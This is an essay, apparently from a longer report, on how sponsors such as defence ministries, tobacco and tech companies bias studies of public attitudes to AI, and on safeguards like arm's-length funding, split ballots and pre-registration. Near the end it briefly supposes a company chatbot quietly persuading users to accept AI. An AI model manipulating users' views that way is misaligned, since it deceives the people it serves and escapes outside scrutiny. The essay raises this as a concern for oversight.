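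ARI announced its results in *New Poll Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The title is accurate about weapons, as 73 percent supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force. On surveillance, 57 percent supported limits on the government's use of AI tools and 26 percent opposed them. The three-quarters figure matches instead the 76 percent who were concerned that such tools could enable unprecedented surveillance, which is not the same as supporting limits. ARI was also a party to the dispute, because one of its vice presidents had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's decision.

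*Focus Poll* (2026), conducted in May by the consultancy Slingshot Strategies, had the clearest fault. Before asking respondents what they thought about AI in war, it told them that Anthropic had refused to help with mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the government had "blacklisted" it and signed with a rival. This account presented one side as protecting Americans from their own government, which could sway respondents who had no view on the subject.

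### Defence institutes and an intelligence agency as sponsors

The Ronald Reagan Institute, part of the former president's foundation, polls Americans on defence and foreign policy. Breaking Defense's *Poll finds increasing support for international engagement, Golden Dome spending* (2025) reports that the institute publishes its annual defence survey just before officials, lawmakers and defence contractors gather for its forum in California. Defence companies help sponsor the forum, and the people attending can immediately use a finding that the public wants more weapons.

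Some of the questions help to produce such findings. In the Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026), interviewers told people that the war with Iran had used up many missiles, that rebuilding the stocks could take five years, and that the country might be less able to protect itself until then. They then asked how important it was to expand the production of military equipment, and 63 percent said extremely or very important. The Reagan Institute's *Reagan National Defense Survey Shows Record Public Support for Taiwan, Ukraine* (2025) reports that 88 percent wanted more manufacturing capacity "after learning of" China's lead in shipbuilding. The release does tell readers that this information came first.

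The 2026 survey also tested messages. Half the sample heard five reasons for staying in NATO and said whether each made them more supportive. For each reason, between 60 and 66 percent said yes. Nobody heard a reason for leaving, so the institute learned which argument for its own position worked best but not how well that position would hold up against opposing arguments.

Seventy-five percent of respondents were concerned about China developing more advanced AI than the United States. The same worry raises support for AI weapons in other polls, but this survey included no question about autonomous weapons. The institute published every question with its results, including awkward ones. For example, 65 percent agreed that the country would be better off withdrawing from international affairs to concentrate on problems at home, up from 57 percent a year earlier.

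Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, has a more direct stake in AI. Axios describes it as nonprofit and nonpartisan. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded it to strengthen America's position in technology against China, and he has also backed a company that makes military drones. Gallup's question about foreign rivals matches the project's concerns, and Axios notes that the result echoes how defence officials describe the competition. But when the poll asked without mentioning rivals, it found more opposition than support, and the partners published that result too.

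The review by Biały and colleagues at the University of Manchester summarises 251 studies. According to its acknowledgement, a security research partnership paid for it with money from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The funding terms also required a check before publication that the paper did not break the Official Secrets Act or reveal sensitive, classified or personal information. Readers cannot know whether this check changed the text.

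The paper does not obviously favour its sponsor. It describes military AI as the most controversial use in the security field and reports a survey in which 41 percent saw autonomous weapons as beneficial and 71 percent were concerned about them. Its sharpest criticism is of recent research on trust in AI, which Biały and colleagues found largely aims, "tacitly or openly", at successful deployment or at finding what stands in its way. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times per paper on average, although only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about trust.

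Some of their advice would still be useful to an agency that wanted more acceptance. They say that endorsement by institutions people already trust, such as universities and independent regulators, can make an AI system more credible. They also note that an institution may come to seem more trustworthy by handling AI responsibly. GCHQ could seek endorsement in good faith, by submitting a system to outside scrutiny, or it could merely recruit a respected institution to speak for it.

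### Raising trust and calibrating it

Military research on trust examines whether and when soldiers will rely on a machine. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began Air Combat Evolution, a programme in which software flies dogfights while the pilot attends to the wider battle. The programme's researchers fitted aircraft with sensors that recorded pilots' bodily reactions, to help gauge whether they trusted the software. DARPA, which paid for the work and described it publicly, said it aimed to measure, calibrate, increase and predict pilots' trust.

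Aiming to increase trust in a system can conflict with aiming to calibrate it, because calibration means getting people to rely on the system as much as its performance deserves, which is sometimes less than they already do.

Suppose software labels vehicles in drone images as military or civilian. It is right 90% of the time in open country but only 60% of the time in towns, where walls and parked cars cause errors. A soldier working alone is right 75% of the time in either place. The table shows the average number of correct labels if soldiers examine 100 vehicles in each place.

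| When soldiers follow the software | Open country | Town | Total correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Half the time | 82.5 | 67.5 | 150 |
| Always | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Only in open country | 90 | 75 | 165 |

A trainer who moved soldiers from the first row to the third could report an enormous rise in trust, but the soldiers would still mislabel 50 vehicles. Soldiers in the last row mislabel only 35, because they distrust the software where it is weak. If the trainer persuaded them to follow it everywhere, they would make 15 more mistakes.

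Operators can trust a weapon too much. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned in training to trust the software. Jungherr and colleagues cite research showing that people who monitor an automatic system can lose track of the situation and find it hard to intervene, so a human who is formally in control may not have control in practice.

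In ITIF's poll, 79 percent of Americans said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. That requirement protects people only if the human can disagree with the machine. If a research programme succeeded in making operators trust their software unconditionally, a human would still make the final decision, but the requirement would no longer serve its purpose.

A trust study therefore needs to record how often the system was right, as well as how far soldiers relied on it. Without the accuracy figure, nobody can tell whether greater reliance was an improvement. Like the tobacco companies testing their products, an armed force has reason to want an accurate answer, because it could lose battles if the answer is wrong. A contractor selling the system has less reason, since a high trust score helps the sale whether or not the trust is justified.

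### A British paper on making war more acceptable

In September 2013 the *Guardian* reported on a paper about the public's reluctance to accept casualties, which it had obtained from the British Ministry of Defence under the Freedom of Information Act. The ministry's in-house think tank, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, had written the paper in November 2012. The paper recommended a constant information campaign to influence the press and public, and a lower profile for the ceremonies in which hearses carried dead soldiers through British towns. It also suggested greater use of unmanned vehicles, private contractors and special forces, arguing that losses among special forces affected the public less.

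The ministry answered that the centre's job was to challenge established thinking and that the paper was not official policy. That is a fair point, because government think tanks do write down ideas that ministers reject. The paper shows that officials were treating public feeling about deaths as an obstacle to manage and saw unmanned technology partly as a way around it, but it does not show that the ministry adopted the plan.

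The paper also argued that people will tolerate casualties once they are convinced they have a stake in the war, a view compatible with democracy. If the public is not convinced, a government can make a better case or stay out of the war. Keeping British casualties out of public view would let it avoid both. Unmanned systems have the benefit that fewer soldiers die, but this may also weaken one of the reasons voters question a war.

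Protecting troops was the most common reason Carpenter's respondents gave for supporting autonomous weapons, and one of the arguments Horowitz tested. A pollster who asks only whether people would accept a weapon that protects their soldiers will not learn whether they would also accept the additional wars it might make possible, which is the question the paper raises.

### What the law forbids

American law limits what the Pentagon can do with such ideas at home. Congress regularly forbids agencies to spend money on "publicity or propaganda" that it has not authorised, and a permanent 2009 law applies the ban to the Defense Department's activities within the United States. Neither defines the phrase, but the Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor that had earlier examined Nevada's grants, interprets it to cover material that glorifies an agency, serves a purely partisan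 purpose or hides that the government is its source.

That reading lets officials explain and defend their policies openly, as a democratic government must, but it also leaves room for less open methods. In 2008 the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon had cultivated retired officers who appeared on television as independent military analysts, giving them briefings and access. The GAO concluded in 2009 that this had not broken the ban. It found no evidence that the Pentagon had paid the officers for favourable comments or tried to conceal its contacts with them, though viewers usually did not know about those contacts.

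The ban applies only to government money, so it does not cover a defence company, think tank or foundation that spends its own. The Reagan Institute can test arguments for military spending and publish the most persuasive. The ban does not clearly cover opinion studies either, because measuring what people think is not publicity, even if someone later uses the findings for publicity. Congress permits recruitment advertising. The GAO can declare that an agency has misspent money, but it cannot prosecute anyone.

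Britain has no equivalent spending ban for central government. Under conduct codes and conventions, officials' publicity should be objective and not serve a political party, but a campaign to make military operations more acceptable might comply if ministers had approved the operations.

### Secrecy and the soldier's right to say no

Parliament left GCHQ outside the Freedom of Information Act, the law that let the *Guardian* see the defence ministry's paper. If GCHQ commissioned an attitude study and did not publish it, outsiders would have no right to request it. The review that GCHQ helped to fund could include only published work, so it cannot show whether unpublished studies of public attitudes had similar findings.

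Armed forces have good reasons to keep some test results secret. An enemy who knew that a targeting system failed in towns would hide in towns. But soldiers need the same results to know when to distrust the system, and citizens need them to judge a survey question that describes it as more effective than the alternatives. A deployer can give the results to soldiers and withhold them from citizens, who then have to take the pollster's description on trust.

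Soldiers may find it harder than members of the public to refuse to take part in a study, because the request may come from a superior. The Pentagon's rules on research with human subjects forbid superiors to influence a subordinate's decision to take part, and normally bar them from recruitment sessions. Britain's defence ministry has a research ethics committee that reviews such studies.

These protections depend on someone classifying the activity as research. American rules do not count certain operational activities for defence or intelligence as research, and an exercise in which soldiers practise with a new system may count as training. Trainers can then record how often each soldier overrode the software without asking for consent. A soldier who knows this may follow a doubtful recommendation to avoid seeming unable to adapt, and the record will then look like evidence of trust.

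Even a voluntary questionnaire has this problem if soldiers think their commanders will read the answers. Carpenter's respondents had joined YouGov's panel as private citizens, and no officer could see their answers. Her sample probably included too few soldiers to support conclusions about the armed forces, but those few could answer freely.

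## Safeguards for studies of attitudes to AI

If soldiers suspect that their commanders will read a questionnaire, somebody else needs to collect it. Readers of a company's poll need a way to tell whether the company shaped the answers. Researchers have proposed safeguards for both problems, but hardly anyone has tried them in studies of attitudes to AI. Most of the evidence on how they work comes from studies of air pollution, tobacco and social media.

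### Two institutes that took company money

The cigarette makers picked the subjects their economists wrote about. With arm's-length funding, an interested party still pays, but a separate body decides what to study and who does the work. That body's independence depends on details of the arrangement that outsiders rarely read.

The Health Effects Institute in Boston studies how air pollution affects people. It grew out of a dispute over a 1977 American law that required vehicle manufacturers to test the health effects of their emissions. The manufacturers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were on bad terms, and their rival studies settled little. Greenbaum (2022), then the institute's president, calls this "dueling, defensive science" in his slides *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*. EPA's administrator and the companies' chief executives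 agreed to set up a joint institute, which opened in 1980. By 1986, 24 vehicle and engine manufacturers were funding it alongside EPA (GAO, *Air Quality Standards*, 1986).

The two sides agree on the members of the board but have no say in other appointments. The board appoints one committee to choose studies by competition and another to review the results. Sponsors can say which subjects matter to them when the institute writes its five-year plan, but they have no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing the studies. Researchers must report every analysis they performed. The institute publishes the results, welcome or not, with the review committee's commentary. It takes no policy positions, because the board fears that people would then read later results as support for a position already taken.

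Greenbaum ran the institute, so its publications are better evidence than his description. One recent study, led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University, found that national limits on tailpipe emissions had probably reduced harm to newborns, while local measures against traffic congestion had done little. The institute published this finding even though the manufacturers that fund it pay to comply with those limits. The institute takes no policy positions, but its annual report came close to one by saying that the study joined a large body of evidence "in support of such regulations" (Health Effects Institute, 2025).

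The arrangement is weaker against a sponsor that pays less. EPA gave the institute $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). HigherGov, a website that compiles federal grant records, lists an award of $15 million for the five years from September 2025. EPA may support the institute through other grants too, but on these figures its contribution has fallen by 40 percent before inflation. The record also lists "Protecting and Bringing Back American Auto Jobs" among the award's funding goals. Nothing suggests that this goal has influenced a study, but it shows that a government can come to share the industry's interest, in which case the two sponsors no longer balance each other.

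The cigarette company Philip Morris International announced the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in September 2017, pledging $80 million a year for twelve years for research into ending smoking. The foundation said its bylaws kept tobacco companies from influencing how it spent the money. *Philip Morris International-funded 'Foundation for a Smoke-Free World'* (van der Eijk, Bero and Malone, 2018) examined those bylaws, the certificate of incorporation and the pledge agreement, and found "multiple loopholes". According to *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire*, a study of press coverage, the company's payments depended on the foundation working towards goals that matched the company's own. The foundation's president appointed the board members, who each received $50,000 a year.

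Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* uses tax returns to trace the foundation's funding and spending. Philip Morris International was the only funder, and its payments fell from the promised $80 million a year to $45 million in 2020 and $17.5 million in 2022. In September 2020 the parties changed their agreement to say that the foundation would be free from "improper influence" instead of "influence". They also added that nothing in the agreement stopped the foundation from exchanging information with the company. The foundation spent $7.6 million on communications in 2018. Only about one in six of the grantees on its 2019 tax return seemed to work in academic institutions.

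In 2023 the company ended the agreement with a final payment of $122.5 million, equal to seven years of funding at the 2022 rate. This removed the threat of further cuts, which should have made the foundation more independent. But STOP's *Analysis of Global Action to End Smoking's Tax Returns* (2025) says that the work of the foundation, which took that name in 2024, still supports the industry's interests. If so, a likely reason is that a lump sum does not change the staff, grantees and aims an organisation acquired while its funder could still cut its budget.

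In *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023) compared four years of the foundation's activity with earlier tobacco industry efforts to shape science and found marked similarities. They work at the University of Bath, which also runs Tobacco Tactics, and the group STOP campaigns against the industry, so these critics are not independent of one another. But anyone can check the tax returns and the wording of the agreement.

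The main difference between the two bodies is that the Health Effects Institute had sponsors who wanted opposite answers. Manufacturers would have objected to a study that exaggerated the harm from exhaust, and EPA to one that played it down. A fund for research into attitudes to AI would lack this balance if only AI companies paid for it, however many joined, because they all gain from acceptance. Adding money from a government that wants faster adoption would not correct this. The fund would need money from groups that lose if a survey overstates public support, such as trade unions or consumer bodies.

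### Refusing the money

Many health organisations refused to work with the foundation on any terms. In January 2018 the deans of 17 schools of public health in the United States and Canada said they would not work with it because they regarded its money as tobacco money (*Heated tobacco products* gives the statement's background). A year later the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) turned down its offer to collaborate and advised governments to do the same, as *Public health round-up* reports. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* says the organisations refused entirely because of the foundation's funding, not its arguments. They would therefore have refused to work with its grantees whether or not their findings were sound.

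These organisations followed the reasoning of Article 5.3 of the WHO's tobacco treaty, which obliges governments to protect their health policies from the industry. Its guidelines describe the conflict between the industry's interests and public health as "fundamental and irreconcilable". Under the guidelines, governments should meet the industry as little as possible, make public any meetings they hold, and reject partnerships and voluntary agreements with it. The article governs policymaking, and universities, journals and research funders decided for themselves to refuse tobacco money for research.

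Gilmore and colleagues credit the article with much of the progress in tobacco control, though they acknowledge that the industry now works through third parties and lobbies ministries that know little about the treaty. They want governments to apply the same principle to other industries. They see a conflict between profit and the public interest whatever the product, and think the product affects only how much harm comes from ignoring that conflict.

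The strict rule is hard to apply to AI because one of the guidelines' four principles rests on tobacco products being lethal, while many AI products are useful. Researchers who refused all contact with AI companies would also lose access to data about how people use these products. The rule therefore suits surveys of attitudes to AI, which universities can run without the companies' help, better than it suits studies of how AI affects its users.

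A government that deploys AI cannot refuse money from the deployer, because it is the deployer. A useful provision in the tobacco guidelines is that governments should treat a state-owned tobacco company like any other. By the same reasoning, a survey of attitudes to military AI paid for by the ministry that wants to buy it should be treated like a manufacturer's survey.

Gilmore and colleagues suggest taxing the industry as a compromise between refusing its money and accepting it. The tax would go into a fund that someone else runs, with criteria to stop companies from claiming credit for the research or influencing it. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026) proposes independent agencies that would collect money from social media companies, invite applications and choose the projects. A company cannot threaten to stop paying a tax,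 but someone still sets the yearly budget and can cut it. Congress cut much of the funding for Nevada's researchers, whose grants came from compulsory fees on nuclear electricity.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

ICOSI's contract allowed it to keep METRA's finding on prices from European officials. The best-documented attempt to prevent that kind of control while working with a company is a set of studies of how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 American election. Meta, which owns both platforms, ran the studies with outside academics. Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, followed the project for three years as an independent observer. He watched about 350 online meetings, read drafts and emails, and interviewed people on both sides.

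Hendrix (2023) interviewed Wagner for *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* after the first four papers came out. The outside academics controlled the study design, the interpretation of the results and the framing of the papers. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no pay from it. Wagner judged the work rigorous and trustworthy. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, he and several of the researchers also said that Meta supplied nearly all the data they asked for and did not try to influence them.

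Wagner still advised against using the project as a model, because it had "independence by permission". Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let the academics invent new features and test them on users. The academics never held the raw data and had to watch on a shared screen while Meta's staff ran the analyses. Meta refused one team's request for data on who follows whom. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data, since another team on the project had some. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but would probably not volunteer information.

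Meta also influenced which results the public saw first. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments before the other papers, and they had told Wagner that the experiments were the least likely to show large effects. When the four papers appeared, many headlines said that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Wagner himself gives an innocent explanation for the order, which is that experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish.

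Wagner thinks that to be truly independent, researchers should not depend wholly on the company for money, and should hold the raw data, be able to learn from the company's staff how the product works, and decide the order of the work. Most of this is easier to arrange for an opinion survey than for a study of a platform. The polling firm has the answers and can share them with anyone after removing the names. An AI company that kept a survey's raw data to itself would have a much weaker excuse than Meta had.

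An observer like Wagner can describe a veto but cannot overrule it. Critics on a steering group can object before the study begins, as they did in the "GM Nation?" debate, where a mixed board controlled the questions and the report. Critics are much less useful if someone else has already fixed the subject, as on the Food Standards Agency's group, where the two critics could only resign.

*Securing independence in global health oversight* includes a checklist, written for committees that oversee health programmes, that can be used to compare such bodies quickly. It rates each aspect of a committee's independence as 1, 3 or 5, with 1 the best. For publication, a committee gets 1 if it can publish without prior clearance, 3 if it needs no clearance but its members feel diplomatic pressure, and 5 if it needs approval. The "GM Nation?" board would get 1, and METRA's contract would get 5.

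Critics and supporters can also design and run a study together. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) argues for this approach, called adversarial collaboration. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that the time he had spent on published replies and rejoinders "would have been better spent doing something else". Supporters and opponents of the Ontario sweet corn trial exchanged such letters for years. They could instead have agreed on the signs in the shop and repeated the trial in one summer.

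Critics need time to do their work and money to pay for it. In 2007 the environmental groups had five days to comment on the second drafts of the nuclear materials. Meta's academic partners could afford to work without payment because their universities gave them research assistants and even a public relations firm. Wagner notes that experts in many other countries have no such support, so a rule against payment would exclude them. Nevada's grants paid for a large body of critical research, and they worked because the payer did not choose the questions. A fund like the one Gilmore and colleagues propose could pay critics of a deployer's survey on the same terms.

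### Checking what participants see

After the British nuclear meetings, the Market Research Standards Board faulted the research firm for lacking independent checks of its client's claims, an audit trail and a final review. The board was examining a failure, so there is no example of the same firm using these safeguards and producing a fairer result. But the case does suggest that good intentions are not enough, because the firm was asked at the first stakeholder workshop not to present assertions as facts without a source, and a reference sheet still included the claim that nuclear power was substantially cheaper than wind.

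Meta's studies suggest that the audit trail should also cover what the sponsor does outside the questionnaire. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the time of the 2020 election. These reduced the amount of such content while the researchers were measuring its effects, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare to fitting air filters to factories only while somebody is measuring their pollution. The journals' reviewers and editors did not know about the measures.

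An AI company could similarly influence the results without changing the survey itself. It could run advertisements in the weeks when interviewers are telephoning, or change how its chatbot answers questions about AI regulation. The figures would be accurate at the time but might no longer be a month later. The sponsor could be asked to declare, in a page or two, its campaigns and product changes during the fieldwork.

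### Fixing the analysis in advance

Researchers who pre-register a study publish their questions and planned analysis before they collect data, so readers can see if the plan changed. Jungherr and colleagues pre-registered their survey on military AI, so they could not present its surprising result about people who see AI as risky as one they had predicted.

Pre-registration protects less against a sponsor. Meta cited the pre-registration of its election studies as a sign that it had hidden nothing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reply that researchers often depart from their plans, and that one of those studies had about three dozen disclosed departures. A company can also look at the data before it registers anything, which is a greater weakness. Registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish whatever the result, have the same weakness.

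The food industry's council could have polled Americans privately on five descriptions of GM tomatoes, chosen the one people liked best, and pre-registered a national survey with that description. Everything in the registration would have been true even if it left out the earlier polls, so the sponsor has to declare those and any pilots too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend a legal duty on technology companies to disclose at least the nature of their experiments on people, even if the results stay private. A public register of commissioned surveys would extend this disclosure to polling, and the drone company could no longer hide that it had run three surveys.

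Split-ballot tests, such as Carpenter's of the phrase "killer robots", are a better check on wording, because they measure its effect directly.

### Publishing the questionnaire

In 2010 readers could see what was wrong with the Consumers Union poll on GM crops because Consumers Union had published the question and all four answers. Pollsters' professional codes require this. Under the code of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), researchers who release results must say who paid, whom they asked and when, how they drew the sample, and exactly how they worded the question, including any earlier text likely to influence the answers. The British Polling Council requires its member firms to post full tables within two working days of publication, with the questions in the order they were asked. These rules are the main reason that anyone can compare polls on AI or check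 Google's headlines against its national results.

The codes have two gaps. They bind pollsters but not the companies that write the press releases. They also take effect only when somebody publishes a figure, so a client can commission a poll and withhold results it dislikes without anyone breaking a rule. A contract can close the second gap by letting the pollster publish the results after a fixed period, whatever the client thinks of them. The Health Effects Institute's researchers have that freedom, and they must also deliver a full report to the institute.

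### Keeping the measurement apart from the campaign

The American food industry's surveys measured opinion and tested messages in the same questionnaire. The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World went further at its first board meeting in November 2017, when it gave a public relations firm responsibility for its website, its media work and "the global poll development and execution". A firm that must publicise a poll has a reason to write questions that will produce good headlines.

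Meta's academic partners tried to keep their research separate from Meta's publicity. They hired their own public relations team, refused to meet Meta's, and agreed with Meta that its executives would see the first results only a few weeks before publication. This worked in part. Meta wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, before the papers appeared, but held it back when the lead academics objected. Clegg's statement still went further than the findings, according to Wagner and the journal *Science*.

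The separation also had a drawback. The research took so long that Meta's managers had little chance to change the platforms before the 2024 election, and the partners later relaxed the rule. A deployer that wants to improve its product needs the results fairly soon, so a better rule for AI surveys would be to give them to the company's engineers and press office on the same day as everybody else.

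A sponsor can go further by stating in advance which result would make it stop or change its plans. No sponsor in the tobacco, nuclear or GM cases is on record as having done so. Readers can see from such a commitment whether the survey could affect the sponsor's plans, and it is hard to fake because anyone can later compare the result with the promise.

### Complaints that arrive in time

The standards board upheld Greenpeace's complaint nine months after the government had made its decision, by which time the firm had left the scheme. Journals have also been slow. In May 2020 a journal began to publish a special issue by the smoke-free foundation's grantees and staff, under an editor who was also a grantee. The publisher did not add a warning about the editorial process until February 2021. American auditors can rule that a campaign broke the ban on government propaganda, but only after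 the money has been spent.

The judge in Greenpeace's court case ruled in February 2007, before the government had committed itself irrevocably, and ministers had to consult again. A complaints body for studies of attitudes to AI would also have to rule in time, so it would need a deadline for its ruling and a promise by the sponsor not to decide before then. It should also be able to rule on the sponsor's conduct, because officials made the last changes to the materials for the nuclear consultation but only the research firm had to answer for them.

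### A worked example: a survey on AI targeting

Suppose a defence ministry wants to buy software that picks out possible targets in drone images for an officer to approve. It has the money to survey 2,000 people, and its press office drafts the question "Would you support our forces using AI to identify targets, which could help to protect our soldiers, if an officer approves every strike?"

A ministry that wants to deploy AI software could give the budget for a study of public attitudes to the national research council, which would choose the pollster. The ministry could then no longer put pressure on the pollster by threatening to take its next contract elsewhere. The study could also have a steering group that includes critics of the software. A critic might notice that nobody plans to ask whether people would still want the software if it made the government readier to go to war, and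 the group could add that question.

The group also splits the sample. One thousand people hear the press office's question, and the other thousand hear it without the words about protecting soldiers. If support is near 50 percent, the standard error of the difference between the halves is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) = 2.24 percentage points.

The margin of error on the difference is 1.96 times its standard error, or about 4.4 points. A survey would miss a true gap of 4.4 points about half the time, because chance would push the measured gap below that margin. For 80 percent of surveys to detect a gap, the true gap must be 2.8 standard errors, or about 6.3 points. More versions make the test weaker. With four groups of 500, the margin of error on the difference between any two rises to 6.2 points and the detectable gap to 8.9.

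In the survey, 54 percent support AI targeting when the question includes the words about soldiers, and 43 percent when it doesn't. The margin of error puts the 11-point gap between about 6.6 and 15.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If the ministry had not split the sample between the two wordings, it would have announced that a majority supports AI targeting, but now it has to publish both figures. The 54 percent is not false, since people may well support the software if it protects soldiers. But their support then depends on the claim that it does, which somebody has to check.

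The secret test results show that the software is right 90 percent of the time in open country and 60 percent in towns. The research council appoints a reviewer with a security clearance, who reads the results and reports publicly that they support the claim about soldiers only for some kinds of terrain. The ministry does not have to say which kinds, and it can keep much other information secret in the same way.

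| Part of the study | What the ministry publishes | What may stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Who paid, how much, and who chose the pollster | Nothing |
| Questions and materials | Everything respondents saw or heard, and the log of changes | Names of junior staff in the log |
| Evidence behind the claims | The reviewer's verdict on whether the tests support the wording | Accuracy by terrain, sensors, test sites |
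| Results | Both versions, every answer, the registered plan | Details that could identify a respondent |
| Decision | The result that would stop deployment | Where and when the forces would use the software |

The questions and materials cannot be secret, because 2,000 members of the public have already heard them.

The pre-registered plan helps readers judge results for smaller groups. If the analysts compare the two wordings separately in 20 groups, by age, region and so on, and the wording makes no difference in any of them, the chance that at least one gap is significant at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. A press officer could then announce that the mention of soldiers especially reassures young women in the north. Readers who can see from the plan that the ministry intended to compare only the two full halves of the sample will know that this result is weak evidence.

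Before the fieldwork, the ministry also registered a rule that it would postpone deployment if support fell below 45 percent when the question left out the words about soldiers. The figure is 43 percent, with a margin of error of 3.1 points either way, so true support could be between about 40 and 46 percent. Supporters and opponents of the software could dispute whether support is really below 45 percent unless the ministry specifies in advance whether the rule applies to the survey figure or allows for the margin. This ministry's rule applied to the survey figure, so it postpones deployment.

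If the figure had been 50 percent, the ministry could have gone on to the next stage, but the survey would not have shown that AI targeting is lawful or right. That depends partly on what happens in the towns where the software is wrong four times in ten.

### What the safeguards cost

Independent money is scarce, particularly for research on technology companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while American federal grants for the study of misinformation came to $267 million over the whole Biden administration. Most of Meta's money goes on engineering, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in social research. The shortage affects opinion polls less, since American universities and research centres already poll on AI every few months without company money. It is worse for long meetings like the British nuclear events and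 for surveys of many countries. Google and KPMG helped to pay for two of the largest multi-country surveys on AI.

A harder objection is that deployers hold the facts researchers need. A survey question about targeting software has to give its error rate, which only the ministry knows. Heiss and Freiling argue that social media companies have an unusual degree of control, because researchers can analyse a food or a drug but cannot see an algorithm or its input data. The European Union's Digital Services Act now obliges very large online platforms to give approved researchers access to internal data. According to early reports, many platforms have read the rules narrowly and rejected or delayed applications without a clear reason. Casas, Dagher and O'Loughlin (2025), in *How do we get platforms to share data with independent researchers?*, think platforms have strong incentives to comply only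 in part, whatever the law says, and call for pressure from the press and the public as well.

Access of this kind would matter most for chatbots. If a company's chatbot had been persuading people to accept AI, only the chatbot's logs would show what it had told them. No safeguard on a survey would uncover that, so survey safeguards cannot replace a right to inspect the product.

Safeguards can also make a study look better than it is. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call some partnerships between companies and academics "performative collaboration", because the company mainly gains a better reputation from them. In an earlier partnership, Social Science One, academics waited almost two years for Facebook to share its data. After several papers had used them, researchers discovered that the data left out about half of Facebook's American users, those whose political leanings Facebook could not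 detect. Nobody has shown that this was deliberate, but the partnership had made the data seem more credible than they were.

Any of these safeguards can be in place and still fail to protect a study's independence. A steering group may have only one critic, who gets the papers too late, and a foundation with excellent bylaws may depend on a single donor. Gilmore and colleagues cite evidence that disclosing a conflict of interest, the easiest safeguard to adopt, does not reduce the bias and can increase it.

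This is a reason to prefer safeguards that an outsider can test. Nobody outside the foundation could see whether Philip Morris International influenced a grant, but a reader can repeat a split-ballot comparison from published tables, look up whether a sponsor kept its promise to stop, or find in a register a poll that the press release left out. Readers should give little weight to a safeguard if only the sponsor can confirm that it worked, as with Meta's screen-sharing sessions. Wagner's own role is the exception, because Meta let him watch and he then wrote in *Science*, alongside the papers, that nobody should copy the arrangement.
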